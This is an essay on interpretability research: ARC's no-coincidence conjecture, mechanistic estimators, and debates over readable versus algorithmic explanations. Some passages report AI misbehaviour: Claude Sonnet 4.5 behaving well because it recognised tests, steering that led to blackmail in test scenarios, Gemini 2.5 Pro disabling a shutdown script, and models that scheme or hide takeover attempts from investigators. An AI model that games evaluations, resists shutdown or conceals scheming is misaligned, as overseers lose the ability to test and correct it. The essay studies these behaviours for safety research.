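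The principle is nearly trivial unless something limits what counts as a reason. Suppose only one in 2ᵏ networks of a given size has some strange property. Anyone can then describe such a network by its position in a list of all the networks with that property, which takes about k fewer bits than giving its weights. Michael Winer makes the general point in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that a strange property always makes a shorter description possible. But a computer would have to test every possible network to decode this description, and ARC needs explanations that are quick to use as well as short.

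ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture makes this precise for logic circuits. Each circuit C reads 3n bits and outputs 3n bits, and it is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a verifier V that takes a circuit and an explanation π, runs in polynomial time (no longer than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

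1. For every circuit with property P, there is a π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

To see how outrageous P is, take n = 20. About a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in 20 zeros. If the circuit shuffles its inputs at random, each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The chance that none does is

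(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000).

ARC suggests using random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. For n = 20, this gives roughly 10^(70,000) possible circuits, too few for us to expect even one to have the property by luck. Some circuits do have it, however, because of their structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

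V may also accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, and the chance of P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept some circuits on evidence of this kind, so π can be much weaker than a proof. If the 99% were 100%, V could never be wrong, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means roughly that whenever a large circuit never does something, a short proof of this exists. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, reject NP = coNP. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a further assumption, even a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

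### What would refute the conjecture

A refutation of ARC's conjecture would have to show that every fast verifier fails, either because it accepts too many random circuits or because some circuits with property P have no explanation that it can use. In an online discussion of the conjecture, one reader argued that nobody could prove this, because any proof that a family of circuits has the property could serve as the explanation for every circuit in the family. ARC replied that a refutation could instead show that every verifier fails on some circuit, without identifying the circuit.

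Undetectable backdoors hide a pattern from anyone without the secret key, which makes an explanation hard to find. They do not refute the conjecture, because it requires only that an explanation π exist, and π is allowed to contain the key.

There is little evidence about the conjecture so far. When ARC generated small circuits with property P, the reason they had it was obvious on inspection, but this may not hold for large circuits. ARC also proved a similar principle for counting triangles in random graphs, then concluded that the setting was too simple to be informative. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

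One sceptic in the discussion cited Stephen Wolfram's view that many facts about simple programs have no shorter explanation than running the program. ARC agrees that if an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there is probably no deeper reason. Ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 programs, and something with a 1% chance should happen to about ten of them by chance alone. ARC expects a reason only when a coincidence would be unlikely to occur even once among all the cases someone could have picked from, as with the circuits above. Like surprise accounting, this rule is hard to apply to trained networks, because nobody can measure how much selection went into their weights.

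David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, regards the Hadamard conjecture as an awkward case. The conjecture is that, for every multiple of 4, there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. When Matolcsi wrote in 2025, mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but ARC had found no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason for it.

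### Whether logic and statistics combine

Dmitry Vaintrob spent about three months at ARC and left believing that heuristic arguments did not really combine logic and statistics. Statisticians assume a model, such as independence between two quantities, and calculate from it, while logicians prove things. He saw no sign that one formal language could do both.

Divisibility is an example of the problem. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4 and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two were independent, 1/24 of numbers would be divisible by both, but the true share is 1/12. The usual fix is to notice that all these numbers are even. Among even numbers, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6, and 1/2 × 1/3 gives the correct share, 1/6. But proving that the two are independent among even numbers requires showing that the numbers divisible by both are exactly the multiples of 12. This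 already gives the answer, so appealing to independence adds nothing.

Simple assumptions work surprisingly well in both number theory and statistics. Vaintrob thought this was no more evidence of a shared theory than the fact that chemists and information theorists are both interested in DNA.

Vaintrob later withdrew the blanket objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about the ideas behind the no-coincidence conjecture. Explaining a circuit's surprising behaviour can require both logical and statistical reasoning. For example, one part of a circuit might search for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and never find one because the hypothesis is true. Another part might scramble its input into 100 random-looking bits, which will almost never all be zero. ARC's method for random networks already combines the two kinds of reasoning, since it calculates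 the effect of the weights exactly and assumes that the relations it drops are small.

Vaintrob still thinks ARC expects too much generality. Some reasons will never be found because not every true statement has a proof, and cryptography can hide others. In a separate exchange, Vaintrob objected to basing the whole programme on heuristic arguments. Better assumptions about independence can help test an explanation someone already has, but may not help find one. An ARC researcher defended looking for mathematical explanations instead of stories about what a network does, but conceded that ARC had put too much effort into one version of the idea.

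### Random networks that behave like random functions

A version of the no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks needs random networks whose outputs on different inputs are almost unrelated. If the outputs are strongly related, a striking pattern among them may not be surprising. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks meet this condition.

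Each layer of a very wide random network changes the correlation between the layer's values on two inputs. With ReLU, a correlation of 0 becomes 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it approaches 1 with more layers. A deep enough ReLU network therefore gives almost the same output for all inputs of the same length. This happens because ReLU's average output is positive, about 0.399 for a standard normal input. If we subtract that constant from ReLU, a correlation of 0 stays at 0, and a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two.

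Dunbar and Aaronson used an approximation for wide networks to show that the correlation decays exponentially with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on a standard normal input. Tanh and the shifted ReLU both qualify. For these networks, they propose a new version of property P, that no input in a chosen set makes all the outputs negative. They would take a working verifier as evidence that rare behaviour comes with detectable structure. If no verifier exists, inscrutable circuits may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models.

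However, for most activation functions the width has to grow exponentially with depth, so doubling the depth requires squaring the width. Real networks don't have those proportions, and the result doesn't establish whether they behave the same way.

### A stronger conjecture that failed

The matching sampling principle requires an estimator only to match sampling. ARC also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better. The measure is cumulative squared error, which adds up an estimator's errors as its computing budget grows. For sampling, the total is

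σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …),

which grows without limit. A finite total requires the error to shrink faster than sampling's, by roughly a logarithmic factor. ARC found mechanistic estimators that achieve this for several problems, including one about random logic puzzles.

Then an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim, and ARC checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December that the counterexample disproves one form of the conjecture and makes the main form very likely false. They consider it only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, since an estimator could still match sampling on problems where it can't do better. It seems a larger setback for Christiano's bolder conjecture that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the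 best empirical method on every problem.

ARC also lost "strictly beats sampling" as a possible substitute for the missing definition of "mechanistic". The substitute would have been useful because it has a formal definition, and AI systems are much better at searching for something that is formally defined. It would have been imperfect, because methods that run a network on evenly spread inputs often beat sampling without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues write that the work took about a person-year, and that ARC should have foreseen that AI might soon solve such a formal problem.

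### Finding the explanation

Christiano's hope that explanations can be found also comes from the history of mathematics. People have found thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and have reliably explained them the same way. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, now finds far more complicated phenomena, and ARC hopes gradient descent can find their explanations too. But this assumes that the effort needed to explain a phenomenon grows no faster than the effort needed to find it, and the examples from mathematics are tiny compared with a language model.

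One reader of *Returning to ARC* thought that expecting to find these explanations sounded like a bet on P = NP, and Christiano replied that the two are unrelated. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any short explanation that it could quickly check. ARC needs much less, because it only has to explain networks produced by training, and it can observe the training.

Analysing the finished weights of a network scrambled like the programs in the backdoor game would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 plan, as Winer describes it, therefore starts by watching the network during training. It would turn each new piece of structure that appears into advice for a mechanistic estimator, then train the model to lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe.

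Suppose the model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. The advice would include this fact too, so the estimate could reflect the danger even if no human knew about it.

Chess is a useful test case because its rules are easy to write down. Christiano thinks an explanation should make it possible to estimate how often each of two chess programs would win from a given position, using the rules of chess and the workings of both programs instead of playing the games. This estimate should be more accurate than one from playing games with the same amount of computation. If the programs are evenly matched and draws are ignored, 100 games measure the win rate to within about five percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate using the same amount of computation would have to be more accurate than that.

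Such an explanation should also show when a program plays below its ability. The estimator would give the program a lower chance of winning in those games, because a correct explanation has to include whatever makes it lose. The estimator's output would never include a statement that the program "isn't trying". Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, except that its inputs are easier to describe.

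### What the search would spend its effort on

Matolcsi thinks explanation becomes hardest when a model learns from real-world text. A language model that reads "Barack" will usually continue with "Obama". The reasons lie in American history rather than in the model, so an explanation of the model has to accept this pattern as a brute fact. But if researchers can accept any regularity as a brute fact, they can also accept "the model behaves well when asked", and then the explanation doesn't help them predict whether the good behaviour will last.

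A search with a limited budget would also have to choose what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the search is rewarded for connecting facts, it might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it finds anything dangerous.

Giving credit only for explaining training performance creates the opposite problem. An honest model and a model that behaves well only until it can safely stop may perform equally well in training, so finding the difference between them would earn no credit. Researchers would need a search that reliably explains scheming but ignores the countless other details that also don't affect performance.

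One reply was that training already solves a similar problem. A model memorises Obama's name but learns a general rule about falling fruit, without being told which to do, because that lowers the loss. A well-designed loss for explanations might likewise treat as basic only what the model had to learn as basic in training. Deliberate deception would not qualify, because the model arrives at it by reasoning from other things. Matolcsi was unconvinced, because training is usually thought to work by favouring simple models that fit the data, and that preference doesn't rule out scheming. The search for explanations would need some other preference, and Matolcsi could not see what it would be.

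Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC no longer plans to choose. It now aims to explain all the learned structure in a purely computational system, with an explanation about as long as the network's weights. The explanation should help with typical questions about the network, but a very specific question may need extra advice. The estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer. Even the value of a queen in chess, which ARC once thought it might have to accept as a brute fact, should follow from the rules and the two players.

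Some facts about the world would still have to be learned from data, and ARC would prefer these to be simple. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to represent, whereas the claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would produce it as a basic fact about the data.

This is a good answer to which facts to accept, but a weaker one to the problem of scheming. A complete explanation would include a dormant mechanism, but the search needs a test for whether its explanation is incomplete. The matching sampling principle limits only the average error, so an explanation could satisfy it while omitting a mechanism that almost never acts. Christiano acknowledges that the new plan is more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps.

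Matolcsi put the full programme's chance of success at roughly zero, while people at ARC usually put it at 10% to 20%. But Matolcsi also said there would be grounds for hope if a single method could explain several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. ARC has not yet explained the network with 432 parameters.

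## Whether a person must be able to read the explanation

Even if the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that network, people may not be able to read the explanation. ARC expects networks in general to contain mathematical structures too complex for people to understand fully. It imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which an algorithm would use to calculate an estimate. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. ARC contrasts this "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that almost all other interpretability researchers want.

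Some circuit researchers still hope to understand networks completely, and they want an explanation that a person can follow. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to share that hope, but it now judges its work mainly by whether the work helps with a useful task, even if most of the model remains unexplained.

### What a reader gains

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, argues for readable explanations by comparing a network to a faulty program. A programmer can add print statements, each of which shows one value at one point, and try to piece together what went wrong. With a debugger, the programmer can inspect the program as it runs and may notice several wrong assumptions at once, including some they did not know they were making. A failure rate, whether it comes from sampling or deduction, is more like a print statement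 because it measures only what someone thought to measure.

Gao's other reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works has no idea when the fix will fail, but knowing why a safety method works gives people a better chance of seeing which changes would break it.

The evidence that people can read networks this closely comes from models designed to be readable. The circuit for sentences about Mary and John has 1,664 channels, 64 in each of its attention heads, and leaves out the MLPs. Gao's team trained new models with sparse connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. These circuits also passed a harder test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit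 with averages over all the training data instead of over similar sentences. But Gao can only guess that the method will extend to existing models, and concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

One reader of Gao's post objected that people cannot fully understand a model, because it absorbs more detail about the world than a person can hold. A person could look up only the details relevant to one question, but the answer could still be wrong if a hidden structure elsewhere in the model overrides it. Ruling that out would require knowing the whole model. Researchers could settle for good reasons to think that no such structure exists, but even these are hard to find, because when someone removes one component, others may compensate and make it look less important than it was.

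This is a strong objection to complete human understanding but a weaker one to Gao's comparison. Programmers find debuggers useful without reading a whole program. A partial account can show someone where to look next, even if it can't guarantee that nothing else matters.

### Judging explanations by their uses

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind recommends choosing a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones, then trying the simplest methods first. The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's usual tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them.

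Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They did this without working out how the model recognised tests. Sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as features much as transcoders do, did no better despite years of research.

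Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They improved how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but could not tell how useful the improvement was. The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from readable features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that show whether a model has learned facts about a person or place.

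Sometimes the team did not need to look inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told it would be shut down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. The research group Palisade later found that the same instruction did not always work on some Codex models.

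These are good reasons to try simple methods first, but the Sonnet result also shows how a measurable task can mislead. Several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests, but only some made it more likely to resort to blackmail in Anthropic's scenarios. Directions that did equally well on the measured task therefore gave different evidence about how the model would behave outside a test. Nanda's team also acknowledges that a direction could contain something related to misalignment and so cause the behaviour it seems to reveal. The team doubts this happened with Sonnet, but the best way to rule it out would be to learn what the direction does inside the model.

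In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Yogesh worries particularly about tools that describe a model's activations in words, because they "can hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor". Anthropic used such a tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and checked the findings by other methods. In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team followed Google DeepMind's in moving towards near-term safety work.

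The pragmatists' results don't imply that mechanisms are useless. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that continue patterns from earlier in a text) led to better designs for another kind of language model. Nanda's team suspects that some legible structure drives a network's main behaviour, and that a long tail of messy rules also affects performance. The team is content to work with the legible part, but ARC must also account for the messy part, which may determine the error rate, as it seems to in the 432-parameter network.

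### Questioning an explanation that nobody reads

In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked Paul Christiano what use an unreadable explanation of a chess program would be. Christiano agreed that it would not help anyone teach a person the rules of chess. At most, someone could extract the rules by asking a precise question whose answer was the rules. But someone who already knew the rules could use the explanation to estimate how often the program would attempt an illegal move, and to look for positions where it would.

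If the program stopped trying, the predicted chance of winning would fall, though the estimator's output would not include the reason. To see how much depends on the question, imagine a program that normally wins 90% of its games but only 12% against one particular opponent, which it meets once in 10,000 games. Its average chance of winning is

0.9999 × 90% + 0.0001 × 12% = 89.992%.

A person must ask about each game, not only the average, to see the chance drop to 12%. A difficult position could also cause that drop, so the next step is to keep the position and change the opponent. If the estimate returns to 90%, the position is not the reason. A person who asks for the right comparison can therefore learn nearly as much from a series of numbers as from the sentence "it isn't trying against this opponent".

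Christiano would detect an attempted takeover in the same way, by estimating the probability that an investigation of a particular incident would turn up something terrible. That probability should jump when the model begins its attempt, unless the model could hide the attempt from investigators. Because of this, Christiano suggests asking instead what investigators would find if they first shut down all AI systems and chose the most revealing moment to look. He thinks an answer would provide most of what safety requires, but admits that the method is "far from bulletproof".

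### Prediction without explanation

Philosophers have long argued over whether a correct deduction is enough for an explanation. In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain a fact is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. The standard counterexample is a flagpole. If the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, the shadow's length is

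10/tan 30° ≈ 17.3 metres.

The height of the pole and the position of the sun explain the length of the shadow. The same equation also gives the pole's height from its shadow. If the sun is 30° above the horizon and the shadow is 17.3 metres long, the pole is 17.3 × tan 30° = 10 metres tall. This predicts the height correctly but doesn't explain it, because the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that tall.

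This is a problem for ARC's informal definition of "mechanistic", which relies heavily on deduction. Suppose a company discards every network that scores below 95% on a reliable test. Anyone who knows this can deduce that a network the company kept is accurate, without running it or knowing how it works. The deduction is sound, but like the calculation from the shadow, it does not explain how the network gets its answers.

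James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to tell the two directions apart. On his account, an explanation must show how the result would change if someone intervened on its causes. Replacing the pole with a 12-metre one lengthens the shadow to 20.8 metres, but lengthening the shadow by holding a board above the pole doesn't change the pole's height. An explanation is deeper if it correctly answers more of these what-if questions.

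Circuits do well by this standard because researchers already test them by intervention. The circuit for the Dallas prompt correctly predicts that replacing Texas with California will change the answer to Sacramento. A sampled rate alone does not predict what would happen if something changed. A tester can alter the network and sample again, but this tests only one change at a time and gives little guidance about what to alter. A proof covers many possible inputs at once, but it shows only that performance stays above some bound, not how it changes.

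Mechanistic estimates can also answer what-if questions. In ARC's ten-parameter network, the error rate is proportional to the small difference between two coefficients, so halving that difference in both of the wedges where mistakes occur would halve the error rate. Woodward's standard does not require a person to be able to follow the reasoning, so a correct answer would support an unreadable explanation as much as it would support a circuit diagram.

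### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on Woodward and others to define what counts as a mechanistic explanation of a network. Their follow-up, *Evaluating Explanations*, summarises the four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the rule for choosing the next token.
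- Ontic: it refers to real entities inside the model.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous, step-by-step chain from cause to result, not a correlation or a general law.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that someone can test.

Applying these conditions to the four approaches gives roughly the following results:

| Approach | Model-level | Ontic | Causal-mechanistic | Falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
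| Circuit | Yes | If its features exist in the model | If the chain has no gaps | Yes |
| Sampled rate | Not for a chatbot's answers | No | No | Yes |
| Proof based on a mechanism | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, by how tight the bound is |
| Mechanistic estimate | Yes | Depends on the explanation | Depends on the explanation | Yes, where sampling can check it |

The circuit for modular addition comes closest to passing all four tests, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it as an explanation that matches the network's own steps. Circuits in language models pass less clearly. Attribution graphs, for example, use features from a substitute network, and their error terms leave part of the computation unexplained.

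Ayonrinde and Jaburi use an argument from the philosophy of science to defend the reality of such features. They argue that if an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at every layer, it would be a miracle if it were not at least roughly true. This is reasonable when the explanation is simple. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently complicated map can match any algorithm to a network, even one with random weights. A perfect match is unsurprising when such maps are allowed, so the argument works only if there is a limit on how complicated the explanation can be.

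A sampled rate clearly meets only the last condition. For a chatbot, the rate also depends on more than the network. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers depended on whether the software drew tokens at random. This is not a criticism of sampling, which is meant to measure behaviour, not explain it.

The proofs by Gross and colleagues follow the attention mechanism step by step, but they only bound what the rest of the network can do, without showing what it does. No experiment should contradict a valid proof, but a loose bound is evidence that the explanation behind it is incomplete.

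Mechanistic estimates are the hardest to classify, because ARC has not settled what form its explanations will take. Covariance propagation passes, at least approximately, because it follows means and covariances through the network's layers in order. An explanation based only on how a developer selected the network would fail, because it refers to something outside the model. The last condition is also hard to apply, because ARC most wants estimates of failures too rare to check by sampling.

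None of the four conditions requires that a person be able to read the explanation, so even a complete record of every multiplication in a single run would meet them all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that such a record formally proves that the network gives a particular output for a particular input, but they consider it a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They make a similar criticism of zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything about why. They think good explanations compress what they explain in a way that helps people understand it. Compression alone is not enough, since zipping a document makes the file smaller without making its contents easier to understand.

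### Explanation and understanding

Readability therefore seems to be required for understanding but not for explanation. In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021), Thompson uses the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt to separate several senses of understanding, including the feeling of having understood, the ability to use a theory, and having an adequate explanation of a phenomenon. De Regt argues that a person can understand a phenomenon only if they can use the relevant theory, which depends on their skills.

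The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who says the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". This supports ARC's decision to test explanations by their numerical accuracy instead of by whether they make sense to anyone. Testing them this way also makes failure obvious. Christiano says that because ARC has a fairly precise idea of what it means by "explain", it knows that it has not yet explained even its simplest networks.

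Some neuroscientists hold a stricter standard, that any meaningful understanding of a neural network must fit into an amount of information a person can take in, such as a textbook. Thompson would treat this as a preference instead of a requirement, because the true explanation may be complex and because scientists often learn to use theories that once seemed unintelligible. An explanation as large as the network would fail the textbook standard. It would also face the objection in an old joke Thompson repeats, that the best model of a cat is another cat, or ideally the same one. ARC would answer that a copy of a network can only be run on one input after another, whereas ARC's explanation should make it possible to estimate an average directly.

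However, a person who receives only the estimate is much like someone consulting an oracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of an AI that recommends a stock. The user can rely on the AI's past record, but would be better off knowing something about the business, especially if the AI might have motives of its own. ARC's estimator has a similar weakness, because it uses the explanation without checking that it is true. The estimator's record on questions that sampling can answer is some reason to trust it on other questions, but this is an inference from tested cases to untested ones, which ARC forbids the estimator itself to make.

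Circuit researchers depend on a different assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the principle of explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people can understand most of what matters in an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. The alternative is that networks rely heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the principle or define its key terms, but they think circuit research cannot succeed without some version of it. ARC's plan doesn't depend on the principle. If the principle is false, unreadable explanations may be the only kind available for large models.

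### Who chooses the question

Another reader of *Returning to ARC* doubted that even a complete explanation would reveal whether a model is aligned, arguing that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances. Following an instruction to the letter can be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that appear in neither the instruction nor the model. A manager judging whether an employee did what was wanted must likewise consider the purpose of the request, the effects on other people and whether the manager was mistaken.

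To use a complete explanation, someone has to decide which differences inside the model matter. The weights determine what the model computes, but not which differences people should care about. The reader accepted that some questions are precise enough to avoid this problem, such as whether a system opened files it had no permission to read or took an irreversible step without asking.

This objection applies to every approach. A tester has to decide what counts as a failure, and someone writing a proof has to decide what to prove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people always interpret a neural network at a given level of precision, and they add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. In ARC's notation, these choices are the tolerance ε and the score f, and neither can be determined by analyzing the weights.

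An advantage of readable accounts is that they can suggest questions nobody had planned to ask. Nanda's team lists planning ahead among the unexpected things researchers have found inside language models. Someone with only an estimator would first have had to think of planning and define it precisely enough to estimate. An algorithm could search for contexts in which some estimate changes sharply, as with the one opponent in the chess example, but a person would still have to choose which estimates to watch.

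Christiano replies that ARC is starting with questions that have exact definitions, such as who wins a game of chess, and will then move on to things that people can observe and easily define. The hard part comes later, with things that people can recognise but not define. Christiano's example is the presence of a diamond. A mechanism that responds to diamonds in training might be tracking the diamonds themselves, pictures of them or the habits of whoever labelled the data, and ARC would need a way to specify which one it means. Christiano has some ideas for doing this, based on what causes the regularities that people observe, but says they are far from complete.
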